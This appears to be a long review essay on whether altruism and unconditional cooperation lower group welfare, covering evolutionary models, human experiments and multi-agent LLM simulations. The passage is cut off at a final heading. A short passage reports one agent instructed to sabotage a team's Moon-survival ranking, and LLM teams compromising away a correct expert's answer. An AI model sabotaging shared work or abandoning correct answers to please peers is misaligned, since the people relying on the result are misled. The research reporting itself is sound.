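Win-stay, lose-shift exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against one, it meets no retaliation and keeps defecting until its next mistake. Over a long game it averages 2.5 per round and the unconditional cooperator averages 0.5. Members of a population that plays win-stay, lose-shift average 2, so unconditional cooperators do too badly to spread by drift. Exploiting them therefore helps protect the population from defectors, which could invade if unconditional cooperators became common.

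Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to defectors because it tries cooperating with them again every second round. A defector in a population using this strategy averages *b*/2, while everyone else gets *b* − *c*, so the strategy can hold out only if the benefit *b* is more than twice the cost *c*. Displacing defectors requires a larger benefit. Imhof and colleagues show that it must be at least three times the cost, or about 3.6 times if payoffs strongly affect who reproduces. Adding unconditional cooperators does not change this. If tit-for-tat is also available, the benefit need only be twice the cost, because tit-for-tat breaks up the population of defectors and win-stay, lose-shift then takes over. With 10,000 agents and a cost of 1, Imhof and colleagues calculate that defectors dominate the population 92% of the time when the benefit is 2, while win-stay, lose-shift dominates 96.5% of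 the time when the benefit is 2.5.

These results apply when both players move at once. Win-stay, lose-shift no longer repairs mistakes if they take turns. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* finds a stable mixture of strategies for that case, built around a more forgiving reciprocator. Some over-cooperative strategies survive in the mixture, but win-stay, lose-shift limits their numbers by exploiting them. According to the paper, this stability depends partly on the limited set of strategies.

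A benefit-to-cost ratio that protects cooperation may not last either. In 2014 Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin let payoffs evolve along with strategies, assuming that larger benefits cost more to give. Cooperation often collapsed, and the average payoff could fall even while the reward for mutual cooperation was rising. The thresholds above suggest how this can happen. Suppose helping at first costs 1 and gives the recipient 3, and later costs 3.5 and gives 6. Mutual help is then worth 2.5 per round instead of 2, but the benefit has dropped from 3 times the cost to about 1.7 times, and win-stay, lose-shift can no longer keep defectors out.

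### Cooperators who leave the punishing to others

The same problem arises in groups that punish free riders. Punishing is a contribution to the group, because the punisher gives something up and everyone benefits when defectors are deterred. An agent who contributes but never punishes therefore free rides on the punishers, which economists call second-order free riding.

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, modelled groups of five drawn from a population of 100. Each member can pay 1 into a pool, which is tripled and shared equally among all five. Each punisher then fines every defector 1, at a cost of 0.3 per fine. In a group with three punishers, one cooperator who doesn't punish and one defector, everyone except the defector contributes, so each member receives 2.4 from the pool. After subtracting contributions and the cost of punishing, the cooperator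 has 1.4 and each punisher has 1.1. The defector pays three fines and ends at −0.6.

The fines work, but the cooperator does better than the punishers. Without defectors, nobody has to punish and all contributors earn 2, so non-punishing cooperators can drift in just as they do among tit-for-tat players. In a large population, defectors start to gain when fewer than 10% of the contributors are punishers. Hauert and colleagues found that if mutations are rare and everyone has to take part, the population spends practically all its time with everyone defecting, even if it started with only punishers.

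Punishing cooperators who fail to punish made little difference in the model. They can be identified only when someone defects, and when mutations are rare, the population seldom contains punishers, non-punishing cooperators and defectors at the same time. Frequent mutation helped more because it kept supplying defectors for the punishers to punish, which stopped non-punishing cooperators from displacing the punishers.

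The remedy that worked best was making participation optional. Anyone who declines to join earns a safe income of 1, which is more than each person gets when everyone defects but less than when everyone cooperates. When defectors are common, staying out earns more than joining, so participation falls and groups shrink. In a group of two, a contribution of 1 returns 1.5 to the contributor, so even a selfish agent gains by contributing. Contributors then spread, and punishers can become established because small groups contain few defectors to fine.

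| | Punishers | Other cooperators | Non-participants | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must take part | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Participation is optional | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Optional, but nobody can punish | – | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Optional, but punishers also fine non-participants | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% |

The figures give the share of time that nearly everyone in the population follows each strategy. They imply an average payoff, out of a possible 2, of about 1.8 when participation is optional and 0 when it is compulsory. The average is about 1.3 without punishment, and about 1.6 if punishers also fine people who stay out. Unconditional cooperators still displace punishers from time to time under the optional rule, but the population can now recover.

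Some joint projects don't allow anyone to stay out, such as preserving the climate, an example Hauert and colleagues mention. The result also depends on who may punish whom. Their model allows only cooperators to punish, although people in experiments sometimes punish those who contribute. García and Traulsen compared the original four strategies with a set of 24 in which anyone can punish anyone, and cooperation collapsed in the larger set. In a set of nine, where non-participants neither punish nor are punished, the original result held when payoffs strongly influenced which strategies were copied. Which set is appropriate depends on the situation. In a hunt, for example, someone who stays at home can't see who is shirking and so has no basis for punishing them.

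### When more cooperation means less welfare

In the cases so far, welfare has fallen when cooperation fell. But a population can cooperate more and be worse off if the means of producing cooperation reduce welfare by more than the cooperation raises it.

In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) compared punishment with reward in a population of 50 with the same payoffs as Bill and Rose in the cap game. One version contains unconditional cooperators, defectors and cooperators who give up 1 unit of payoff to punish each defector they meet. The other replaces the punishers with cooperators who give up 1 unit to reward each cooperator they meet. Punishment usually produced more cooperation but less welfare than reward. Making punishment harsher without changing what punishers gave up generally raised cooperation and lowered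 welfare.

The payoffs from a single meeting help to explain this. When a cooperator meets a defector, their total payoff is 1. If the cooperator gives up 1 to reduce the defector's payoff by 3, the total drops to −3, which is worse than the 0 two defectors would produce. Punishment can make up for this loss only if it deters enough later defection, and in these populations mutation and chance keep producing new defectors.

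The comparison is biased towards rewards, though. An agent who gives up 1 so that another receives 3 adds 2 to the total, whether or not the reward changes anyone's behaviour. Much of the advantage of efficient rewards therefore comes from assuming that agents can create value just by rewarding one another.

Han and colleagues also modelled an institution that pays for the incentives, and subtracted its spending from welfare. This comparison is fairer to punishment because it includes rewards that cost more than they deliver. When each unit spent gave a cooperator only 0.7, welfare peaked at a reward of about 1.2, with only about half the population cooperating. Larger rewards brought cooperation close to 100%, but the institution wasted about 0.43 for every unit a cooperator received. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 per player in this game, so if everyone cooperates and receives a reward of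 2, the waste reduces that to about 0.14. With punishment that took 3 from a defector for each unit spent, welfare peaked when about 80% cooperated.

In follow-up work, *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues prove that the best incentive for welfare is either zero or close to a target given by a simple formula. They also show that when rewards are efficient and agents strongly favour copying high earners, welfare can rise, fall and rise again as the reward grows. An institution that increased rewards until welfare stopped improving could therefore stop too early. Their simulations on a grid in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) also showed that the incentives that secure cooperation at the lowest cost differ from those that maximise welfare.

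In these models, the losses come from paying agents to cooperate, not from the agents' kindness. A population that cooperated just as much without incentives would keep the whole gain from cooperation.

### Neighbours and networks

In most of the models above, any agent can meet any other. Real agents tend to meet neighbours, relatives or colleagues, who often behave as they do, and this can protect even unconditional cooperators from defectors.

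In the ten-round game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, defectors find it harder to invade if each agent meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population, because defectors gain nothing from meeting each other. If *r* is 0.2, they can invade a mixture of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators only when unconditional cooperators make up more than about 81% of it, compared with 63% when all meetings are random. If *r* is above one third, defectors cannot invade even when everyone cooperates unconditionally.

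Clustering on a network can have a similar effect, but only under some rules for how agents change strategy. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) placed five strategies on networks, including unconditional cooperation, defection, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift. When agents imitated their neighbours, unconditional cooperators died out whatever the payoffs. When agents instead switched to strategies that would earn them more against their current neighbours, all five strategies could coexist, provided the temptation to defect was large enough or some agents had many more links than others.

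Networks can also change in response to cooperation. In a 2018 model by the biologist Erol Akçay, newcomers form some links to their parents' contacts and others at random. Inherited links keep cooperators connected to one another. But when most agents cooperate, each additional link is likely to benefit an agent, so agents who form more links do better and the network becomes denser. Cooperators then meet a wider mix of agents, the clustering that protected them weakens, and defectors can spread. If the act of forming a link lowers an agent's payoff, agents have less reason to add links, and cooperation is more likely to survive.

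## Laboratory experiments with people and with machines

Several of the models above assume that kind people punish less, or that others take advantage of them. Researchers can test these assumptions by having volunteers play simple games for money. Most of these experiments test one step of an argument, so a result can support that step without showing that groups end up worse off.

### Do altruists punish less?

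Carpenter, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Strong reciprocity and team production*, ran a public goods game with 172 students at the University of Massachusetts. In this type of game, members of a group decide how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. The students played ten rounds in groups of four or eight, and the groups changed every round. Each student began each round with 25 units of experimental money and could contribute any part of it. Every unit in the pot paid each member 0.3 units in some sessions and 0.7 in others. After seeing what each member had contributed, students could spend 1 unit to take 2 from anyone they chose.

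Most of the students (89%) punished somebody at least once, and many still did so in the last rounds. Average contributions rose from 45% of the money in the first round to 54% in the tenth, whereas they usually decline in games without punishment.

Carpenter and colleagues inferred each student's altruism and reciprocity by fitting a line that related the student's contributions to what the rest of the group had given in the previous round. They measured altruism by the line's intercept, which is the predicted contribution after a round in which the others gave nothing, and reciprocity by its slope. The average student would contribute about 10 units after a round in which nobody else gave anything, plus 0.4 units for every unit the others gave on average.

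More altruistic students punished less. An increase of one standard deviation in altruism was associated with a decrease of 0.13 standard deviations in spending on punishment, while the same increase in reciprocity was associated with an increase of 0.31. When Carpenter and colleagues gave extra weight to the students whose traits they had estimated most precisely, the decrease associated with altruism was 0.15 or 0.06, depending on which trait they used for the weights.

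Hwang and Bowles cite this result in support of their model, in which goodwill cancels the desire to punish. The correlation is in the direction that supports the model, but it is small, and the two traits are hard to separate. Each student's line is based on nine decisions. Contributions averaged about half the money, so students rarely saw the others give nothing, and the altruism measure, which is the line's value at zero, is mostly an extrapolation. An error that makes a line too steep also tends to make it too low at zero, so the same error may make some students look both more reciprocal and less altruistic.

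The same data give a rough idea of what a group loses when altruists punish less. Students who had received one standard deviation more punishment contributed 0.58 units more in the next round. If punishment fell by 0.13 standard deviations, the next contribution would fall by less than 0.1 units out of 25. The drop might reach 0.2 units if all the other members of a group of eight became more lenient. The estimates of altruism ranged from −19 to 29 units, so a student one standard deviation more altruistic than another probably contributed several units more to begin with. On these numbers, extra altruism would help the group. But the calculation omits students who contributed because they feared a punishment that never came, and in Hwang and Bowles's model this fear keeps contributions up.

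### Generous people and free riders in Russia

Hwang and Bowles's other evidence comes from *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished* (Gächter and Herrmann, 2011), which reports public goods games with 566 people in Russian cities and villages. An earlier version, *The Limits of Self-Governance in the Presence of Spite* (2006), describes the design in detail. The participants played in groups of three, once with punishment and once without. Each had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.5 tokens to each member. Spending 1 token on punishment took 3 from the target. Gächter and Herrmann compared four populations: city residents and villagers, each divided into people under 30 and people aged 30 or over.

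Hwang and Bowles report that people who contributed more punished low contributors less, holding constant the gap between the punisher's contribution and the target's. The 2006 version has the same pattern in all four populations, although the estimate for older villagers is too imprecise to rule out chance.

Holding that gap constant makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose one person contributes 15 tokens, another contributes 10, and both face a free rider who contributed 5. The first sees a gap of 10 and the second a gap of 5. Among older city residents, each extra token in the gap raised the statistical model's punishment index by 0.36, and each extra token the punisher had contributed lowered it by 0.21. The first person therefore punishes the free rider more. By the same calculation, more generous people punished free riders more in three of the four populations, the exception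 being younger villagers.

Contributions are also an uncertain guide to altruism here, since some people may have contributed to avoid being punished themselves.

These groups did not benefit from punishment either. It did not raise contributions in any of the four populations, and average earnings were 29% to 45% lower than in the game without it. Many people punished members who had contributed at least as much as they had. Average spending on punishing these members was 35% to 78% of average spending on punishing those who had contributed less. Members who punished less out of kindness would probably have raised total earnings in such groups. Altruists' leniency harms a group only if the group's punishments do more good than harm, and punishment has little chance to do good in a single round.

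### Do people exploit partners they expect to be kind?

Exploitability is easier to test, because the experimenter can tell people what kind of partner they have. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) told some participants that they were playing with another person and others that their partner was an AI agent. The nine experiments involved nearly 2,000 people, according to *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU, the Munich university where the project was based.

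In the first experiment, 403 people played a trust game. The first player could end the game at once, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player. A trusted second player could share, so that both got 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among second players, 75% shared when the first player was a person, compared with 34% when it was an AI agent.

The second players had not expected the AI to be selfish. Before they learned its choice, 83% predicted that it would trust them, compared with 79% for a human partner. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same position. Participants also cooperated less with AI than with people in the prisoner's dilemma (36% against 49%) and in chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way (56% against 69%).

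Karpus and colleagues used a stag hunt to test whether people simply wanted to beat a machine. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of the partner but earns less than they would have by cooperating. In the experiment, 80% of participants cooperated with AI and 86% with people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People exploited the machines only when doing so earned them more.

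In the last experiment, the partner was more plainly kind, taking a risk to benefit the participant even though it could not earn more than it would have by refusing. The participant could then split the proceeds evenly or take everything. When the partner was an AI, 22% of participants split the proceeds, compared with 43% when the partner was a person, although each figure comes from only about 50 people. Participants who took everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

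But exploiting a kind agent does not by itself lower collective welfare. In the trust game, the two players' points add up to 60 if the first player ends the game, 100 if the second player takes everything and 140 if the second player shares. An AI that always trusted second players like those in this experiment would average about 24 points, less than the 30 it could have kept, but the pair would average about 114 instead of 60. Nobody received the AI's points, so if we count only people's earnings, being exploitable looks even better, because the person gets 100 by exploiting the AI and 70 by sharing.

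Harm could follow if the AI reacted to people's choices. The first player gains from trusting only when more than 43% of second players share. If too few did, an AI that pursued its own score would learn to end the game, and both sides would get 30. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from interacting with people may become less cooperative in this way. An unconditional cooperator would keep trusting, and total welfare would stay higher. In the evolutionary models, defectors spread at the expense of unconditional cooperators, but a game played once cannot test for that problem.

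The experiments also did not compare kinder AI agents with less kind ones, so they don't show that greater kindness invites more exploitation. If anything, participants who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, 54% of those who expected the AI to cooperate did so, compared with 16% of those who expected it to defect. With human partners, the figures were 71% and 17%. Some participants may have assumed that their partner would do whatever they themselves planned to do, but these results give no reason to think that a reputation for cooperating generally backfires.

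According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), people in a more recent study cooperated less in all five games when they knew that ChatGPT was making their partner's decisions. They expected it to be self-serving and became defensive early on, and both sides earned less as a result. Karpus's participants, by contrast, trusted the AI and exploited it.

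### The same games in Japan

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played these games in the earlier study. In Japan, 56% of second players in the trust game shared with an AI and 66% with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42% cooperated with an AI and 41% with a person. An AI that always trusted Japanese second players would average about 39 points, more than it would get by not trusting them.

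In the 2025 abstract, Karpus and colleagues describe exploitation of AI as "absent in Japan", but the evidence better supports the claim that it is less common there. They combined second players in the trust game with players in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation. Of these, 61% cooperated with AI and 69% with people. The gap was not statistically significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The difference between the two countries was clear in the trust game but uncertain in the prisoner's dilemma.

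Guilt may be part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI reported average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5. These are correlations, and Karpus and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including that Japanese participants may be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's success.

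In practice, machines such as self-driving taxis and delivery robots usually earn money for somebody. Karpus and colleagues cite studies in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its earnings went to a human being. Knowing that the money goes to an institution may not have the same effect, though. In replications of the 2021 trust game, half the participants learned that the AI was earning money for an institution, and second players remained keen to exploit it.

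These researchers most often have traffic in mind. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a self-driving car that has the right of way on a one-lane bridge when a human driver approaches from the other end. If the car's makers have programmed it always to be cautious, it has to back off, and the driver can do the same thing the next day. The driver saves time and the car's passengers lose it, so the effect on their combined travel time depends on who could have cleared the bridge sooner.

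### When a machine prevents the crash

People may also become less cooperative with one another when a machine protects them from the consequences. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested this with 150 pairs of people, who drove small robot cars toward each other over the internet on a single-lane road. A driver who left the road to let the other pass slowed by 75%, but if neither did, the cars crashed. Each pair played ten rounds, and drivers earned more of a $1.50 bonus the faster they reached the far end.

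Over several rounds, a pair does best by taking turns giving way. Some pairs drove without assistance. Others had cars that braked automatically before a collision, which gave the drivers time to decide who would move. A third group had cars that steered themselves off the road at the last moment. Half the pairs could also send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!"

| Assistance | Rounds in which only one driver gave way, no messages | Rounds of turn-taking, no messages | Rounds of turn-taking, with messages |
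|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Automatic braking made drivers more likely to give way. Automatic steering nearly eliminated giving way, and no pair using only automatic steering took turns, even when they could communicate. In a further experiment with 60 people, the effects of automatic steering persisted after the researchers switched it off halfway through.

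The payoffs explain the difference. Without automatic steering, a driver who expects the other to go straight has a selfish reason to give way, because a crash is the worst outcome. If both cars will swerve by themselves in time, and this delays them no more than swerving by hand, going straight is never worse than giving way, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. When Shirado and colleagues combined steering with braking, so that the automatic manoeuvre delayed drivers more than giving way voluntarily, drivers who could not send messages behaved much as they did with braking alone.

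The steering system resembles the donor in the Samaritan's dilemma, whose reliable help removes the recipient's reason to make an effort. However, the system changes the outcome of each choice rather than acting as a more altruistic driver. The experiment therefore tests a change in the mechanism, and it shows how protective help can reduce cooperation between the people it protects.

Less cooperation did not necessarily mean lower welfare, because automatic steering also reduced crashes, which had ended 10.7% of the rounds between unassisted drivers who could not send messages. Suppose a driver gets 10 points for a clear run, loses 2 of them by leaving the road, and gets nothing after a crash. At the rates Shirado and colleagues observed, an unassisted pair without messages would average a combined 15 points or so per round. A pair with automatic steering would average about 16 if the system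 prevented every crash. If leaving the road took away 6 points instead, the averages would be 9.2 without assistance and 8.3 with it. Perfect turn-taking would beat both, averaging 18 points with the smaller penalty and 14 with the larger.

In a follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) measured performance directly as 120 pairs played the same game with either physical or virtual robot cars. Drivers reciprocated more with physical cars, but automatic steering outweighed this effect. It again reduced reciprocity, but it also reduced collisions and improved the drivers' performance. The loss of reciprocity might still do harm later, if drivers who had stopped taking turns met in a situation that the system could not handle.

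### People who always contribute

In other experiments, unconditional cooperators made the people around them more cooperative. Across four studies in *Suckers or Saviors?*, Weber and Murnighan (2008) found that the other members of a group contributed more when one member always contributed. The consistent contributors did not appear to lose by this and often gained. Weber and Murnighan's explanation is that a consistent contributor changes what the others believe is normal in the group.

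Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, placed artificial players in networks of 24. Some always contributed everything and others always contributed nothing. People next to a full contributor gave more, but the increase did not spread to those further away. People cut their contributions in response to low contributors as readily as they raised them in response to high ones.

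The estimates from Carpenter and colleagues suggest why steady contributors don't necessarily lose money. Suppose a group of four stays together and each member responds as the students did, adding 0.4 units for every one-unit rise in the average contribution of the other three. If one member permanently contributes 1 unit more, each of the others eventually adds about 0.18, or about 0.55 in total. When each unit in the pot pays 0.7 to every member, the steady contributor loses 0.3 on the extra unit but gains about 0.38 from the others' response. When each unit pays only 0.3, the steady contributor is about 0.54 worse off, but the group's total earnings still rise by about 0.31. The students' groups changed every round, so this calculation only illustrates how large the response could be.

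Reciprocators can find it harder to produce this effect in a group than in a pair, because withholding cooperation from a shared pot hurts everybody, including the other cooperators, rather than only the defector. Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2016) argue in *Institutionalize Reciprocity to Overcome the Public Goods Provision Problem* that reciprocators have trouble coordinating against free riders, and that the resulting inequality discourages them from cooperating in later rounds. An unconditional contributor avoids this problem by never withholding cooperation.

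In *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) found that cooperation did not last in large experiments where people who received a gift could then give to a stranger. Karpus and colleagues cite two studies by Shirado and Christakis in which a few bots placed among people improved coordination and cooperation in the whole group.

### Making a whole group more cooperative

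None of these experiments made every member of a group more altruistic and then measured the group's total earnings. Suri and Watts came closest to changing agents' dispositions while keeping the game the same, but they changed only some of the players. Their game also had no punishment stage, so they could not measure any loss from weaker punishment.

The Russian experiments compare whole populations, although the experimenters did not assign people to them. When the first game had no punishment, city residents aged 30 or over contributed an average of 10.7 tokens and younger ones 7.4. With punishment available, the older residents earned an average of 13.7 tokens. Average earnings without punishment cannot fall below 20 tokens, and the younger residents' earnings dropped by 29% with punishment, so they still earned at least 14.2. The population that cooperated more without punishment therefore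 earned less than the other when punishment was available. The older residents were willing to punish, but compared with the younger ones, they directed much more of their punishment at people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

To test Hwang and Bowles's prediction directly, experimenters could measure each person's altruism and reciprocity, then form high-altruism and low-altruism groups that are equally reciprocal. The groups would play many rounds with punishment, and the experimenters would compare their earnings after subtracting everything lost to punishment. Carpenter and colleagues found that more altruistic students tended to be less reciprocal, so groups chosen for altruism alone might punish less simply because they contained fewer reciprocators.

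## Simulations with AI agents

Experimenters can't easily assemble a group of people who are unusually altruistic but otherwise like everyone else. With AI agents, they can instruct every agent to put the group first, run a game, and then repeat it with instructions to be selfish. No experiment with people has come as close to changing the agents while keeping the game the same, though agents told to be altruistic may not actually be so.

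Most of these agents are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The experimenter describes a game in ordinary words, gives the agent a role and asks for a move. A program calculates the payoffs, reports them to the agents and asks for the next move. For example, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, let agents harvest a shared resource that regrew after each harvest, and ended the simulation if the agents took too much. The agents discussed what to do between harvests. The candidates for leader had personas that ranged from competitive (raising one's own reward and lowering everyone else's) to altruistic (raising the group's reward even if one's own reward fell).

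### Hundreds of agents in three games

Most simulations use only a few agents because asking a model for every move is expensive. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. They collected 9,216 programs from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For half of the programs, the models were instructed to be "collective", "altruistic" or something similar, and for the other half, "selfish" or something similar. The programs then played 20 rounds in groups of 4 to 256. Each program received the number of others that had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

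In two of the three games, more cooperation is nearly always better for the group. One is a public goods game in which contributions double before the group shares them, and the other is a commons that everyone can harvest gently or intensively. Welfare in these games fell as selfish programs replaced collective ones. In the public goods game, groups of Claude or GPT programs collapsed when the share of collective programs dropped to around 40%, and GPT groups with a selfish majority did almost as badly as possible. Gemini's selfish programs cooperated more until the last round, so even groups made up only of them did fairly well.

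The third game has a threshold. If at least half the group contributes, the group averts a disaster and everyone gains 2. Anyone who doesn't contribute also keeps 1. These are the totals for one round in a group of 64:

| Contributors | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64 |
| 31 | 33 |
| 32 | 160 |
| 64 | 128 |

Willis and colleagues found that welfare peaked when about half the programs were collective. Groups of only collective programs contributed too much. Only the thirty-second contributor raises the total. If fewer than 32 contribute, each contributor gives up 1 for nothing. Anyone who contributes after the thirty-second also gives up 1 for nothing.

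This is the clearest case in these simulations of a whole group becoming more cooperative and ending up worse off. But the loss is limited. If all 64 agents contribute, they get 20% less than the best possible total but twice what they would get if none did. The agents also couldn't talk to each other, and a simple rota would have solved the problem. Having 31 contributors is much worse than having 64, so a group that can't coordinate may do better to risk too many contributors than too few.

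Willis and colleagues then let the mixture change. Each of 512 simulated users chose a model and an attitude, and was more likely to copy another user's choice if that user had earned more. The table shows where the populations settled after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
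|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Threshold game | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Commons | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the threshold game, the large groups did no better than a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes, which scores about 24%. Small groups did better partly because some of them contained only collective users, who then earned enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are collective, this happens by chance in one in 16 groups of four, but practically never in groups of 64.

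Selfish strategies caused the harm here, but excessive cooperation may have helped them spread. When contributions are well above the threshold, a free rider earns more without putting anyone at risk, much as defectors profit from unconditional cooperators in the evolutionary models. Willis and colleagues suggest this explanation only for the threshold game. Their results also varied with how strongly users favoured high earners, although large groups remained riskier than small ones. Real users might stay with a familiar brand or care about more than their own payoff.

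### Too little fishing

Restraint can do harm for a simpler reason if agents need to eat. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated fishery in which each agent had to consume a fixed amount every round and was removed if it ran out. The agents didn't know the formula linking their effort to their future catch. They could see how others were doing, punish one another at some loss to themselves, and vote on a norm for the whole group.

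Gupta and colleagues first ran the fishery simulation with groups of ten simple programmed agents instead of language models. Altruistic groups, which started with lower limits on their catch, survived longest when the fish grew back slowly. When the fish grew back quickly, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones because some altruists starved. The largest sustainable catch per round is 5% of the lake's capacity in the slow-growing fishery and 15% in the fast-growing one, so a group that takes only 5% in the fast-growing fishery forgoes two thirds of what it could sustainably catch.

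Language models only partly followed this pattern. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs per condition. In the slow-growing fishery, altruistic instructions helped larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o last longer, while smaller models collapsed early regardless of their instructions. In the fast-growing fishery, smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, and altruistic groups sometimes starved. Mixed groups were not consistently best.

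The choice of model mattered far more than the instructions. In the fast-growing fishery, the model accounted for about 28% of the variation in survival time, while the share of altruists accounted for about 2%. Survival time is also a harsh measure, because Gupta and colleagues counted a group as collapsed as soon as one agent starved, even if the other nine were doing well. Still, the result plausibly shows altruists making an honest mistake by holding back to protect fish that were in no danger.

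Voting helped the selfish groups. When agents could vote on a norm but could not learn from more successful neighbours, groups that started out selfish survived for 38 rounds on average. Groups of all kinds averaged 16 rounds when agents could do neither. In the simulations by Faulkner and colleagues, elected leaders increased welfare by 55% and survival time by 129%. Voters most often chose leaders whose persona was to maximise the group's reward. Faulkner and colleagues also describe an earlier colony simulation by Slumbers and colleagues, who found that less altruistic leaders generally kept the colony alive longer and suggested that selfish leaders were better at making others contribute their share.

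### A generous player among defectors

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each standard tournament began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Two agents got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. After every agent had played every other agent, strategies that scored above average gained copies and the others lost them.

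In the harshest tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so it lasted 1.3 rounds on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, compared with 2.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. By the fifth, Gemini had 16 of the 24 places, and suspicious tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by defecting, had the other eight.

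This is strong evidence that cooperative agents can be exploited, but weak evidence that they make the group worse off. The final population earned little more than 1 point per move, but a population that had defected from the start would have earned no more. GPT-4o mini raised the total for as long as it survived, because a cooperator and a defector get 5 points between them, while two defectors get 2.

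GPT-4o mini was hurt by the low chance of another round as well as by its unconditional cooperation. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation only if that chance is at least 50%, and here it was 25%. Tit-for-tat and its more generous variant died out in the same phase as GPT-4o mini, even though both retaliate.

Cooperation worked better when matches were longer. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini cooperated 88% of the time and grew from two copies to three, while Gemini cooperated 85% of the time and stayed at two. Another tournament with the same chance of ending added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and left out most of the classic strategies. Claude and GPT-4o mini both cooperated in about 96% of their moves, but Claude grew from four copies to five and GPT-4o mini shrank to three. An agent's overall rate of cooperation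 therefore doesn't determine how well it does. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies could be due to chance.

### Teams that split the difference

Cooperativeness can also mean readiness to agree, which causes a different problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave teams of four agents a task that psychologists have long used with people. The team imagines it has crashed on the Moon and ranks 15 items by their usefulness for survival. One agent had NASA's reasoning about every item. After four rounds of discussion, the team chose its answer by majority vote.

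The teams' rankings had about 79% more error than the expert's own, and 82% more when the team was told who the expert was. On a similar task about a fire at sea, the figures were 56% and 59%. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

The transcripts suggest that compromise was one reason teams did worse than their experts. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and that their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but still proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon task, teams that compromised more fell further short of the expert, with a correlation of 0.55. Teams whose other members deferred to the expert did better. The gap also grew as Pappu and colleagues increased team size from two to eight.

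Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger models on science, mathematics and general knowledge. They report that teams scored 6% to 41% below what they would have scored by always picking an agent with the right answer when there was one. The best single model is a fairer standard, and it got 29% right on the hardest set of questions. Teams scored 28% on that set without help and 36% when Pappu and colleagues told them which agent was strongest on each question. With that information, teams beat the best single model on four of the five sets of questions.

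Compromise has advantages too. When one agent was told to sabotage the ranking, the result was hardly worse, probably because the others diluted its views just as they diluted the expert's. Averaging also works well when errors cancel out. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), a team of five small models did better at rough numerical estimation than any of its members. On problems where one member with the right answer should be enough, mixed teams did better than their average member but no better than their strongest one.

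Pappu and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from training models to be helpful and agreeable. They haven't shown this, but suggest comparing such models with versions that haven't had that training. Without that comparison, the evidence links compromise to poor results in these teams but doesn't show that more agreeable models make worse teams.

### Sellers who avoid a price war

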